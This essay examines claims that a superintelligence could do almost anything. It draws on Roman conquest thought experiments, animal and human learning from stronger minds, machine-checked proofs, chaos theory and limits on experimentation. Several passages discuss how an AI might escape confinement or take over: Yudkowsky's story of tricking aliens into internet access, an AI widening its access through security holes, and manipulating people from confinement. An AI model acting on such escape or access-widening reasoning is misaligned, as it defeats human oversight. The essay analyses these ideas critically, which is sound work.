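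Scott Alexander, then writing as Yvain, objected to the analogy itself in *How would you take over Rome*. He argued that modern people know more than the Romans did but don't have much more raw intelligence, whereas an AI would have a real advantage in intelligence. A high-tech society also gives a troublemaker many more opportunities, such as hacking into a nuclear launch system. So he treated the conquest of Rome as an upper limit on how hard it would be for an AI to take over today. He then invited readers to say how they would do it alone, starting anywhere in the world in AD 1, with near-perfect intellect, everything humanity knew in 2012, and no citizenship or legal record.

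Few of the replies propose starting with a battle. One reader would go to China, predict that the Yellow River was about to change course, and use that prediction to rise at the imperial court. Another would befriend the future emperor Tiberius on Rhodes and ask to become his heir. Others would sell penicillin or cheap glazed pottery. The sceptics answered that a printing press is useless without paper, and that Roman metal was too poor for a steam engine. One recalled the ancient story that Tiberius put a glassmaker to death for inventing unbreakable glass.

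We can learn little about AI from the plans that depend on foreseeing floods and plots, since no machine would have a record of future events. The rest support Hanson's view of where power comes from, because the visitor always has to win over people who already have land, workers and soldiers. But they also suggest that someone with valuable knowledge and no army has ways to win them over. XiXiDu may well be right about 100 people who fight an empire from outside, but an AI that people were paying to work inside their companies would start from a better position.

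### Capability and control

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object to the word "intelligence". In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, they argue that what matters is power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. Human bodies and brains have changed little since before we had technology, yet modern humans can alter the planet's climate. They attribute this power to our tools, and they regard AI as another tool. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who use AI.

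They make an exception for tasks that demand great speed. In chess, a human working with a program can hardly do better than defer to it. But they think few important tasks are like chess. Where people need superhuman speed, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, they think people can build a narrow automatic tool and stay in charge of the whole system. They also predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Chance, they argue, limits how well anyone can forecast such events. They suggest that an AI that raised more money for charity than a professional wouldn't refute the prediction about persuasion, because people often give willingly.

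Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely, but because they distinguish capability from power, they would try to stop capable systems from acquiring power. They divide the feared disaster into two steps. AI systems first become so capable that they acquire great power, and people then lose control of them. Writers who fear superintelligence have mostly given up on preventing the first step and try instead to give the machine good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would give each system only the access it needs for its task, watch for unexpected behaviour, install automatic cut-outs, and design its actions so that people can reverse them. They expect much human work to consist of this kind of control, partly because a poorly controlled AI would make too many mistakes to be good business.

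The proposal has a precedent in computer security, and it doesn't require anyone to out-think the machine. Its weakness is that acquiring power is itself a capability. A system that could find security holes could widen its own access, so the two steps aren't as separate as the argument requires. People who rely on AI to match AI also need their own systems to be on their side, which is in doubt. And owners may hand over access because it is profitable, as in the scenario Alexander finds most plausible. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that competition has often driven companies to neglect safety, and they look to regulators to correct this.

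### What the believers take for granted

Between them, the critics identify three assumptions behind the claim that a smart enough machine could do almost anything.

1. **Enough data is at hand.** The promise to reverse ageing depends heavily on this, because the necessary facts about cells may not be in any database. Breaking into a computer depends on it much less, since an attacker can test an idea in seconds.
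2. **Opponents stay still.** A cure for cancer has no opponent who thinks, but a takeover does, and the people under attack would change their defences and use AI of their own.
3. **Plans carry themselves out.** Every feat on Urban's list requires somebody or something to move matter, whether or not anyone resists.

A machine could be dangerous even if all three assumptions were false, as long as people gave it data, trust and equipment. The critics disagree about how likely that is. Cegłowski, Kelly, Brooks and Hoel reject both the idea that a superintelligence would be all-powerful and the danger that it would take over. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to stay in control, though they take accidents, misuse and arms races seriously and leave military AI out of their analysis.

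Hanson rejects only the sudden leap by a single machine, and expects machines to do most of the economy's work eventually. XiXiDu argues that the danger requires many doubtful things to be true at once, but doesn't claim that it is impossible. Grace, who wrote perhaps the most thorough of these critiques, still considers extinction by AI a reasonable concern, but doesn't see how anyone could come to think it overwhelmingly likely.

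## Can people follow reasoning that is beyond their own?

Nobody can test the incomprehension claim directly, because no superintelligence exists. But there is evidence from animals that learn from people, and from people who learn from machines that already beat them at something. Understanding a result can mean seeing that it works, checking that it is right, or knowing why it is right. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, and people with headaches could see that it worked. Doctors could check this by comparing it with a dummy pill. But nobody knew why until 1971, when the pharmacologist John Vane showed that it stops the body from making certain chemicals involved in pain.

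### What bees can learn

Bees can learn more than Urban's comparison suggests. In *Achieving arithmetic learning in honeybees and examining how individuals learn* (2019), Howard, Avarguès-Weber and colleagues describe training honeybees, whose brains have fewer than a million neurons, to add or subtract one. A bee flew into a Y-shaped maze and saw a card with a few shapes on it, which were blue if she had to add one and yellow if she had to subtract one. She then chose between two more cards, and found sugar water at the right answer and a bitter liquid at the wrong one. After a hundred trials, the bees chose correctly in roughly two-thirds of the tests, compared with the half expected from guessing.

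Other honeybees learned to pick whichever of two cards had fewer items. When the experimenters then included an empty card, the bees treated it as having fewer items than a card with one or two, although they hadn't been trained on empty cards. This may not require a complex mind. *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network* reports that an artificial network trained only to recognise objects in pictures also had units that responded to empty displays.

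Some researchers doubt that these bees use numbers at all. A card with more shapes usually also has more edges, and a bee could respond to those. *Non-numerical strategies used by bees to solve numerical cognition tasks* (MaBouDi, Barron and colleagues, 2021) found that bees did this. Even if bees do count, they manage only small numbers. *Numerical Cognition in Bees and Other Insects* (Pahl, Si and Zhang, 2013) reviewed the experiments up to then and found that the insects couldn't tell apart quantities greater than four. Howard's group later got honeybees to tell four from five by punishing wrong choices as well as rewarding right ones, so part of the limit came from the training.

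The most relevant experiments use puzzle boxes. In *Bumblebees acquire alternative puzzle-box solutions via social learning*, Bridges, MaBouDi and colleagues (2023) trained a few bumblebees to open a box in one of two ways, and the method they were taught spread through their colonies. But some bees in colonies without a trained demonstrator also opened the box, though less skilfully, so the bees had learned only what a bee could discover alone.

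The experiment in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* used a harder box. A bee had to push one tab aside, which earned her nothing, before she could push a second tab and reach the sugar. Colonies that had the box for up to 24 days never opened it, and the experimenters had to put a temporary reward behind the first tab to train demonstrators. But a third of the untrained bees that worked alongside a demonstrator learned to open the box without ever getting a reward for the first step. So a bee can learn a trick that a much greater mind devised and that she could not have found out for herself. She can see that the trick works, but there is no sign that she knows why anybody built the box.

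No experiment suggests that a bee could learn Keynesian economics, which can explain why jobs may disappear when everybody tries to save more at once. To follow that explanation, a student needs to understand money, wages and what people would otherwise have bought, and each of these depends on other ideas. In these experiments, bees learned one or two rules at a time and often got them wrong. Urban is therefore right about bees, and the harder question is whether people would be in the same position.

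### Chess and Go lessons from machines

AlphaZero learned chess entirely by playing against itself, so its ideas didn't come from people. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to find some of those ideas and teach them to people. AlphaZero's network turns each position it evaluates into a long list of numbers. The researchers looked for patterns in these numbers that distinguished positions where the program chose a particular kind of plan, and treated each pattern as a possible concept. They then discarded concepts that human games already contained and concepts that a weaker network couldn't learn from examples.

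Four top grandmasters tried positions illustrating the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new positions illustrating the same concepts. All four improved. Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero may contain knowledge that people lack, but that this knowledge is "ultimately not beyond human grasp".

That conclusion is a little too broad. With only four players, practice or luck could explain some of the gain. The researchers had also removed whatever the weaker network couldn't learn, so the experiment shows that people can pick up some of AlphaZero's knowledge but gives no evidence about the rest. And a grandmaster who finds the right move in a new position has recognised a pattern, but may not be able to say why the move is good. Still, these players were near the top of human ability, and they learned something new from a program that hadn't been trained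 on human games.

Go provides evidence on a much larger scale. Minkyu Shin and colleagues, in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), analysed more than 5.8 million moves professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to estimate the player's chance of winning after each move, and compared it with the chance after the move the program would have chosen. Professionals made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. They also played more moves that nobody had played before, and these new moves became associated with better decisions.

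This fits the idea that players learned to think differently. But a player who memorises the openings a program plays most often will also make better decisions, without necessarily knowing why those openings are good. Shin and colleagues claim only that the programs "may have prompted" players to explore. The best programs still beat professionals. In chess and Go, people can learn a good deal from a stronger mind without being able to follow everything it does.

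Board games are also unusually easy to learn from, because the rules never change, players can try a position as often as they like, and they soon find out who won. Mathematicians have had a harder time learning from their machines.

### A proof that nobody can explain

Computers can now check mathematical proofs completely, so mathematics separates checking from understanding better than any other subject. The usual tool is Lean, a programming language for writing proofs. Take the proof that the square root of 2 is not a fraction. If it were, it would equal a/b for some whole numbers a and b with no common factor, and a² would equal 2b². Then a² would be even, so a would be even too, and we could write it as 2c. That gives 4c² = 2b², or b² = 2c², so b would also be even. But then a and b would have the common factor 2, which is a contradiction. A textbook can take for granted that a number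 with an even square is even, but Lean requires a proof of this step and of everything else down to the axioms. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from the ones before it.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, in 372 families of related results, that an unreleased model had largely written. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and that most results took about three hours of computing at the level of ChatGPT Pro. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), about 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean.

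Problems soon appeared in the unchecked majority of the manuscripts. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that within a day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London and an expert on Lean, looked at thirty manuscripts in his own field. Only seven struck him as notable, and only one had a Lean proof.

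Some mathematicians couldn't read the papers. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems. The colleague said that if he had received it as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin". Dongryul Kim, a number theorist in London, found that one of OpenAI's proofs simplified his own research but didn't make clear why the result was true. Vedomosti's *FT* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times article, reports that weeks later Kim still didn't know whether anybody understood the proof.

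A larger example followed on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. He published some 17 million lines of Lean instead of an ordinary paper. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) describes how volunteers checked it. By 22 November, Lean's own checker and four independently written kernels had accepted the proof, although a few other checks were still running. The Lean community and the people who maintain its library of mathematics declared "full confidence" in it. Some people were suspicious because the announcement came a day after Anthropic's stock-market debut, but outsiders ran the checks.

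Buzzard, who helped to verify the result, said in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* that mathematicians know the proof is correct, but "we just don't know what the proof is". Alpöge does not understand the proof much better. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he admitted that his own account of the parts Claude worked out "might make zero sense". In December, International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that the Oxford mathematician James Maynard was delighted that the problem had been solved but noted that no human yet fully understood the proof.

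Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote a draft of a rival proof, about 900 pages long, without AI. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that mathematicians are still working through it. Masullo presumably understands his own argument, but nobody else can yet be sure that it is right. By contrast, volunteers checked the machine's proof, which is vastly longer, in about a day.

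### Too deep or just badly written?

An argument can be unreadable because it is badly written, so the 17 million lines don't prove that machines now have thoughts we can't follow. Alpöge first said that a version of the proof in ordinary language ran to more than 250,000 pages. He later admitted that this was a joke and that the real figure was about 60,000, according to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. He added that he expected most of it to turn out to be unnecessary.

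The ideas in these proofs don't look entirely alien either. OpenAI's October release included a proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, with a 199-page explanation. Mathematicians who analysed it found many familiar ideas. Jonathan Keating of Oxford says that people had toyed with these ideas but perhaps lacked the courage, the foresight or "the mental capacity to put together" such a proof. At first glance, he thought Claude's proof of the full hypothesis used completely different ingredients. Ana Caraiani, Kim's supervisor at Imperial College, still regards Claude's proof as largely a victory for human mathematics, because it builds on structures that people created.

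Understanding might still take a very long time. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries match. They showed that every map must contain at least one of nearly two thousand arrangements of countries, and used a computer to show that none of these could appear in a smallest map that needed five colours. Other mathematicians reduced the list to 633 arrangements in 1997. But fifty years after the first proof, nobody has found a proof that a person could reasonably check by hand. As with the colouring of the whole numbers up to 7,825, mathematicians understand how the proof works but can't say briefly why the result is true.

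So far the mathematical evidence supports a modest version of the incomprehension claim, that machines can produce correct results much faster than people can understand them. It doesn't show that any of these results is permanently beyond us, because a few weeks is too short a time to tell. These machines are also not superintelligences, which might be much harder to follow but might also be much better at teaching.

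### Why checking is often easier than finding

Suppose a wedding organiser has to seat sixty guests at three tables, and she has a list of the pairs who refuse to sit together. There are 3⁶⁰ ways to assign the guests to tables, or about 4 × 10²⁸. A computer that tried a billion a second would need more than a trillion years to try them all. But if somebody gives her a finished seating plan, she can check it against the list in a few minutes.

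Some methods are much faster than trying every seating, but on the hardest cases the work required by every known method still grows exponentially with the number of guests. Problems whose solutions are quick to check belong to a class called NP. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in this class have no quick method of solution, although nobody has proved it. For such problems, a weak mind can supervise a much stronger one. The organiser can check the planner's seating without knowing how he found it or trusting him.

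Lean extends this to proofs that are too long for anybody to read. A person who wants to rely on Alpöge's proof has to trust the kernel, a small program that several people have written independently. She also has to make sure that the theorem at the end of the file is the Riemann hypothesis, which Lean can't check. Volunteers did this by reading the definitions, which was manageable because the statement is short, however long the proof is.

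In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman writes that he believes results verified in Lean, but that this is "basically an appeal to authority". He doesn't think he knows a result is true until he has studied the proof and convinced himself. That standard for knowledge seems too strict, since we know the Earth is 150 million kilometres from the Sun though few of us have checked. But he is right that a certificate of correctness doesn't show its reader why a result is true.

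A computer check may not even cover the reasoning that the reader has been given. In September, OpenAI released a written solution to a form of the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations of fluid flow, together with a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the two don't match. Hansen thinks the Lean code probably contains a solution, and OpenAI says that its models may have found two different proofs. So somebody who studied the written solution might have been trying to understand an argument that no computer had checked.

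### Plans that nobody can check in advance

Checking an answer is not always easier than finding it. If a planner reports that no seating will keep the feuding guests apart, he may have no short proof, and the organiser may have to repeat much of his search. Plans that have to survive an opponent can also be hard to check. A chess player who claims a forced win needs an answer to everything the other side might do. If the opponent has thirty legal replies at each turn, there are 30¹⁰, or about 590 trillion, possible sequences of replies over ten turns. Most of them can often be ignored, but recognising which ones takes much the same skill as finding the plan.

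A bigger difficulty is that many plans depend on facts nobody knows yet. A chemist can check the structure of a new drug in an afternoon, but she can't tell from the structure whether it will harm people who take it for ten years. The woman who preferred river water to air conditioning could at least have settled the question by building the air conditioner and feeling the cold air.

Understanding a plan may not be enough to check it, even when the plan rests on Keynesian economics. In 2009 the American government spent heavily to lift the country out of a recession, as Keynes would have advised. Economists who understood the theory behind the plan disagreed about whether it would work. They still disagree about how many jobs it created, because nobody could observe the same economy without the spending.

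Checking also gets harder when the planner wants to mislead the checker. For several years programmers competed in the Underhanded C Contest to write a short program that looked innocent to an expert reader but secretly did something harmful. Entrants succeeded with a few dozen lines of code, even though the readers were as intelligent as they were. Lean is a strong defence against this in mathematics, because its kernel checks whether each step of a proof is valid, regardless of how persuasive the argument looks. No such check exists for a plan to reorganise a country's hospitals, because nobody can define "better hospitals" as precisely as Riemann stated his hypothesis.

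People often accept plans they can't check. A patient agrees to surgery because the surgeon has done the operation hundreds of times and other surgeons can judge her work. A superintelligence could build a similar record on small plans whose results appear quickly and can be undone. But that record would be weaker evidence about a large, irreversible plan, and no human expert could judge it.

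## How much can be worked out by thinking alone?

Some of the facts a superintelligence would need for Urban's feats, such as why cells age, may not be recorded anywhere yet. Kelly coined "thinkism" for the belief that more thought could fill such gaps. Yudkowsky has argued that a much better mind would need surprisingly little evidence, though he doesn't claim it would need none.

### The third frame of a falling apple

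He made the argument in a short story, *That Alien Message* (2008). In the story's world, the average IQ is 140 on our scale, and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night the stars begin to change. Once a second, a star becomes 256 times brighter or dimmer, and astronomers record the changes as ones and zeros. The changes stop after a month and a half, when there are 4,194,304 bits. The bits form a grid of 512 columns and 256 rows, with 32 bits in each cell.

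After years of work, one of the two leading theories is that the grid is a flat picture of objects in five-dimensional space. Ten years later a second grid arrives, in which some of the objects have moved slightly, and physicists begin to guess at the forces between them. The third grid shows how the motion is changing, which forces a major revision. The fifth looks almost exactly as they expected. The grids are frames of a video, and people eventually become reasonably sure that aliens are running their universe on a computer. The aliens turn out not to be very bright. People persuade them to allow internet access, then trick one of them into mixing the contents of some vials, which grow into tiny machines. From the first conversation to the escape, half a billion years pass for the humans and three days for the aliens.

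The humans in the story stand for a superintelligence, and the aliens stand for us. Yudkowsky's point is that even Einstein came nowhere near using what he saw efficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam "would invent General Relativity as a hypothesis" by the third frame, though it might still rank Newton's theory higher. (General relativity is Einstein's theory that gravity is a curvature of space and time.) The superintelligence might even guess the theory from the first frame, if it could see how a blade of grass bends.

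Critics often reply that a finite amount of data limits what anyone can deduce. Yudkowsky agrees, and says that one more bit can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining hypotheses, weighted by probability. Twenty bits could therefore at best single out one hypothesis among about a million equally likely ones, and n bits could single out one among 2ⁿ. The basic equations of physics would probably fit into a few thousand bits, and one of the aliens' frames has four million. So the limit may be far above anything we are used to.

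Yudkowsky's ideal reasoner uses a method called Solomonoff induction. It considers every computer program that could have produced the data, gives each program a weight that halves with every extra bit of length, and throws out the programs that the data contradict. Nobody could carry this out, because there are infinitely many programs and, as Turing proved, no general way to tell which of them will ever finish. Yudkowsky uses it only as a standard of comparison. He would bet that even a superintelligence won't come close to it, though not at very extreme odds.

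Even the humans in the story need more than thought. They read a handful of the aliens' physics papers, learn more from the aliens' experiments than the aliens did, and use the aliens' laboratories to make their machines.

### Many theories, few frames

In 2023 titotal, the blogger who compared Carlsen with Stockfish, wrote a long reply to the sentence about the apple. titotal, who has a doctorate in computational physics, reads the sentence as a claim about deduction. A monkey at a typewriter could type Newton's equations by accident, so the machine counts as deducing the equations only if the frames give it good reason to believe they are true.

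titotal accepts that the first few frames would teach the machine a great deal. In the second frame, the middle of a red patch has shifted more than its edges, and some markings have vanished on one side while others have appeared on the opposite side. The machine could infer that the patch is a solid object turning in three dimensions. A third frame could show that the object is speeding up. But later frames mostly repeat what the earlier ones showed, and titotal asks what frame 2,001 could add to the first 2,000.

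Bayes' rule makes this precise. For two theories A and B and some data D,

P(A|D) / P(B|D) = P(A) / P(B) × P(D|A) / P(D|B).

To get the odds on theory A against theory B after seeing the data, multiply the earlier odds by the probability of the data under A divided by its probability under B. If both theories predict the same pixels, that ratio is 1, and a billion frames leave the odds unchanged. A video of an apple contains millions of bits, but hardly any of them depend on which theory of gravity is true.

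Newton's theory differs from many of its rivals in claiming that all masses attract one another, but a webcam can't detect that attraction. Two apples of 100 grams each, half a metre apart, attract each other with a force of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons. In ten seconds, that would move each apple by about a billionth of a metre (titotal's figure is ten times smaller, apparently because of a slip). A light breeze pushes billions of times harder. If two apples fall side by side, the video shows both accelerating downwards and neither moving towards the other, which looks like evidence against Newton. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between lead balls in 1798, but he needed balls of about 160 kilograms, a very delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

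Many other theories fit the frames. The ground might pull on everything with a constant force, objects might carry an unseen charge, or the camera might be on a spaceship that is speeding up. To prefer Newton's theory, the machine would have to assume that something out of shot is about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in view. Even then it couldn't tell how the pull changes with distance. Over a one-metre fall near the Earth's surface, gravity strengthens by about three parts in ten million under Newton's inverse-square law, and by about five parts in ten million under an inverse-cube law.

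General relativity would be harder still to detect. The early evidence for it was that Mercury's orbit drifts 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts, and that starlight bends by 1.75 arcseconds as it grazes the Sun. An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree. The pictures of an apple and some grass in titotal's post were also a trick on readers, because they came from computer animations whose code included neither theory of gravity. A machine that deduced general relativity from them would have been wrong about the world they showed.

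titotal is right that nobody could deduce either theory from three frames. Yudkowsky's sentence is easier to defend as he wrote it, because he says only that the machine would have general relativity on its list. Einstein himself began from the thought that a person in a closed box can't tell gravity from acceleration, so a machine that took the spaceship seriously would have part of the theory already. But a machine with a long list of theories that fit equally well doesn't know which one to rely on.

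People sometimes have the data for a discovery long before anyone makes it. The astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported the extra drift in Mercury's orbit in 1859, and nobody could explain it convincingly until Einstein showed in 1915 that it follows from his equations. A superintelligence that had read everything people have recorded would start with far more than three frames, as titotal accepts, and it might find many cases like Mercury's.

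In Urban's story, the machine works out a theory that unifies general relativity with quantum mechanics in an hour of thinking. Physicists already have several candidates for this theory, of which string theory is the best known. They can't choose between them because the clearest differences appear at energies about 10¹⁵ times higher than the largest particle collider can reach. The machine's theory would be one more candidate unless it also explained something we have already measured, such as the mass of the electron. A better mind might find a theory that did, and then we'd have good reason to believe it.

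### Twelve bounces

Even a machine that knew the laws of physics perfectly would need to know the present state of the world to predict the future. In 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force and the position of every object, and could see the future as plainly as the past. *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, by Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson, uses chaos theory to argue against this idea. In a chaotic system, tiny measurement errors grow exponentially, so approximate knowledge of the present soon becomes useless for predicting the future.

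Heninger explains this with a simplified game of pinball in another post for AI Impacts. Three round discs, each with a radius R of 2 centimetres, stand in a triangle, with gaps L of 5 centimetres between them. The table is flat and has no friction, and the ball bounces perfectly. The player wants to keep it bouncing between the discs for as long as possible.

Suppose the ball is heading for a disc along a line that misses the disc's centre by a distance b. It strikes the surface at an angle θ from the straight-on point, where b = R sin θ. If b is wrong by a small amount db, then θ is wrong by db/(R cos θ), which is at least db/R. The ball's new direction is wrong by twice as much. By the time the ball has crossed the gap to the next disc, its position is therefore wrong by at least (2L/R) × db, which here is five times the original error. After N bounces, an initial error ε has become at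 least

ε × (2L/R)ᴺ = ε × 5ᴺ.

If the player knows the starting position to within the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, the error after 12 bounces is 244 million times larger, or 2.4 centimetres. That is more than the radius of a disc, so the player can't predict whether the ball will hit the next disc.

Heninger says that Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which limits how precisely anything can have both a position and a speed, stops anyone from placing the ball more accurately than an atom's width. That seems wrong for something as heavy as a pinball, because by a rough calculation, the limit for an 80-gram ball is nearer 10⁻¹⁷ metres. But the correction makes little difference, because a starting position ten million times more precise gives the player only ten more bounces.

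In general, an error in a chaotic system grows roughly as ε × e^(λt), where t is the time and λ measures how fast errors grow. If predictions become useless once the error reaches some size Δ, they last for a time

T = (1/λ) × ln(Δ/ε).

The horizon T grows only with the logarithm of the measurement precision, so each tenfold improvement adds the same amount to it, about 1.4 bounces on Heninger's table.

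Heninger and Johnson say that after about ten days, weather forecasts do worse than a guess from historical averages. Meteorologists usually put the ultimate limit for day-to-day weather at about two weeks. The atmosphere may be even harder to predict than the pinball table, for a reason the meteorologist Edward Lorenz gave in 1969. Small eddies change faster than large ones, so measuring smaller and smaller eddies extends the forecast by less each time. In a standard model of turbulence, an eddy half as wide as another changes in about 63% of the time. If errors take five days to spread from the second-largest eddies to the largest, they take 3.15 days to spread up from the next size down, about two days from the size below that, and so on. Infinitely many of these steps add up to only 13.5 days, so in this model even perfect measurement of everything above the tiniest eddy wouldn't give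 a three-week forecast.

Averages can sometimes be predicted even in a chaotic system. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Paris on a particular day next year, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. Heninger and Johnson think a superintelligence could be better than we are at predicting such averages, though in some systems the averages also change unpredictably.

AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) also suggests that brains may be partly chaotic, which would make people harder to manipulate. It describes a familiar kind of story in which a confined AI says something that slightly changes your tone of voice with the next person you meet. This sets off events that no human could follow, and they end with the AI's factories ready to kill everyone. AI Impacts calls such arguments ridiculous, because at some point the AI would have to predict something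 unpredictable. It adds that even a perfect copy of a brain might behave differently from the original within a second.

This is a good objection to the story about the tone of voice, but a weaker one to the idea that a machine could manipulate people at all. Swindlers manipulate people without predicting their neurons, by watching how the victim reacts and changing their approach.

### Steering instead of predicting

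Heninger concludes that someone who can't predict a system can't plan a strategy that works consistently. But he notes that professional pinball players do very well. They catch the ball on a flipper, aim it at a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers, and avoid the parts of the table where its path is chaotic. Critics of his post replied that this undermines his conclusion, because the players' scores depend on controlling the ball and hardly at all on predicting its path.

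Control needs much less precision than prediction. Suppose the player could see the ball and nudge it after every bounce. The error would grow fivefold before each correction, but it would not build up over many bounces. To keep it below 2.4 centimetres, the player would need to know the ball's position only to within about half a centimetre, rather than to within the width of an atom.

Engineers already control some unstable systems by adjusting them constantly. In a fusion reactor, magnets adjust many times a second to keep the violently unstable hot gas off the walls. Some systems can be controlled without measuring anything. A pendulum balanced upside down normally falls over, but it stays upright if a motor shakes its pivot up and down fast enough. Often it's easiest to avoid the problem. A government that wants fewer deaths from hurricanes can stop subsidising houses on exposed coasts,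 which doesn't require knowing where the next storm will land. Similarly, a player who cared only about the score in a game could open the machine and change the number on the display.

But anyone who wants to steer a system has to be able to reach it. The player who nudges the ball needs a hand inside the machine, and the fusion engineers need magnets all round the gas. AI Impacts notes that people can partly control the weather by seeding clouds, but they would have to adjust the seeding every day as new errors grew. Because weather is chaotic, a small push in the right place could eventually divert a storm, but to choose that place a superintelligence would have to predict the push's effects, which it can't do beyond the same two-week horizon.

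Chaos rules out Laplace's all-knowing intellect, so a superintelligence couldn't plan a long series of unattended steps and expect them all to work. Chaos would be much less of an obstacle to pursuing a distant goal if the superintelligence had sensors, money and helpers and could correct its course as it went.

AI Impacts also discusses an argument by Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman that intelligence matters less for longer-term goals, because detailed prediction fails and people fall back on rules of thumb. Their evidence is that in Sweden doctors, lawyers and economists have higher measured cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. AI Impacts points out that politicians and executives may also need other qualities, such as charisma. It expects a superintelligence's advantage over long periods to be smaller than people think but not close to zero.

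### Waiting for the world

Planners who can't deduce or predict something usually have to try it. In his reply to Urban, Muehlhauser objected that a lot of knowledge comes from interacting with the world, and that a learner must sometimes wait for a slow natural process. For a machine, he wrote, "even a 1-second experimental test is 'slow'". To a mind that thought a million times faster than ours, that second would feel like eleven and a half days. Urban's machine takes ninety minutes to go from human level to 170,000 times beyond it. In that time it could run at most 5,400 one-second tests if each depended on the result of the one before.

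A thousand one-second tests would take about 17 minutes, so a superintelligence could progress very quickly by our standards in fields like software, where each test takes seconds. In fields where a test takes a year, it would have to wait like everyone else.

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei borrows a way to think about this from economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and once it runs out of planes, hiring more pilots doesn't help. He suggests asking similarly about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon. He thinks five other factors limit what intelligence can do.

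| Limiting factor | One of Amodei's examples | How a smarter agent might get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals develop at a fixed pace | Find ways to learn from cells in a dish what now takes live animals |
| Need for data | Particle physicists can't choose between their theories | Help to build a bigger accelerator |
| Intrinsic complexity | The motion of three bodies under one another's gravity | It could predict only slightly further ahead |
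| Constraints from humans | Legal requirements for clinical trials | Improve the trial system, or help create places with less bureaucracy |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | It couldn't |

Amodei rejects the idea that superior intelligence would transform the world within seconds or days, and says that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust". He also thinks it implausible that better minds would add very little. He expects other factors to limit what intelligence can do at first, but to limit it less over time as it is used to get around them. Asking how far these factors limit intelligence is more useful than asking whether a superintelligence could do "almost anything", because the answer can differ from one task to another.

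Amodei is most optimistic about biology. He estimates that roughly one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of the field's progress, and he thinks that more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. One reason is that the same few people often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Another is that many came years later than they could have. For example, he says people had known about CRISPR, a bacterial defence system, since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes.

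The history of CRISPR supports him only in part. In 1987 Japanese researchers noticed odd repeats in a bacterium's DNA without knowing what they were for. In 2005 several groups compared DNA sequences and found that the stretches between the repeats matched the DNA of viruses. A quicker reader could have made that discovery as soon as laboratories had sequenced enough viruses. But scientists still needed experiments, published in 2007, to show that the repeats help bacteria resist viruses, and several more years of laboratory work to find out which parts cut DNA. More intelligence would have shortened the 25 years, though nobody can say by how much.

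### Mathematics and the laboratory

If intelligence is held back by having to wait for experiments and other physical processes, AI should get furthest in subjects that don't require them. Mathematics is the clearest case, because a mathematician needs no new facts about the world and a computer can check an answer quickly. The proofs of late 2026 fit this. OpenAI's model needed about three hours of computing for most of its October results, and volunteers took about a day to check Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had been open since 1859.

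In biology both the work and the checking take longer, as a discovery Anthropic announced on 23 September 2026 shows. Its scientists asked Claude to search a huge collection of DNA data for interesting new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 950 copies of Claude spent 21 hours on the search, picked out 3,500 candidates and narrowed them to the 20 most compelling. One copy noticed a repeating pattern of DNA beside the gene for an unusual reverse transcriptase. The pattern resembles CRISPR and occurs mainly in viruses that infect bacteria. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes this as a discovery Claude made "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

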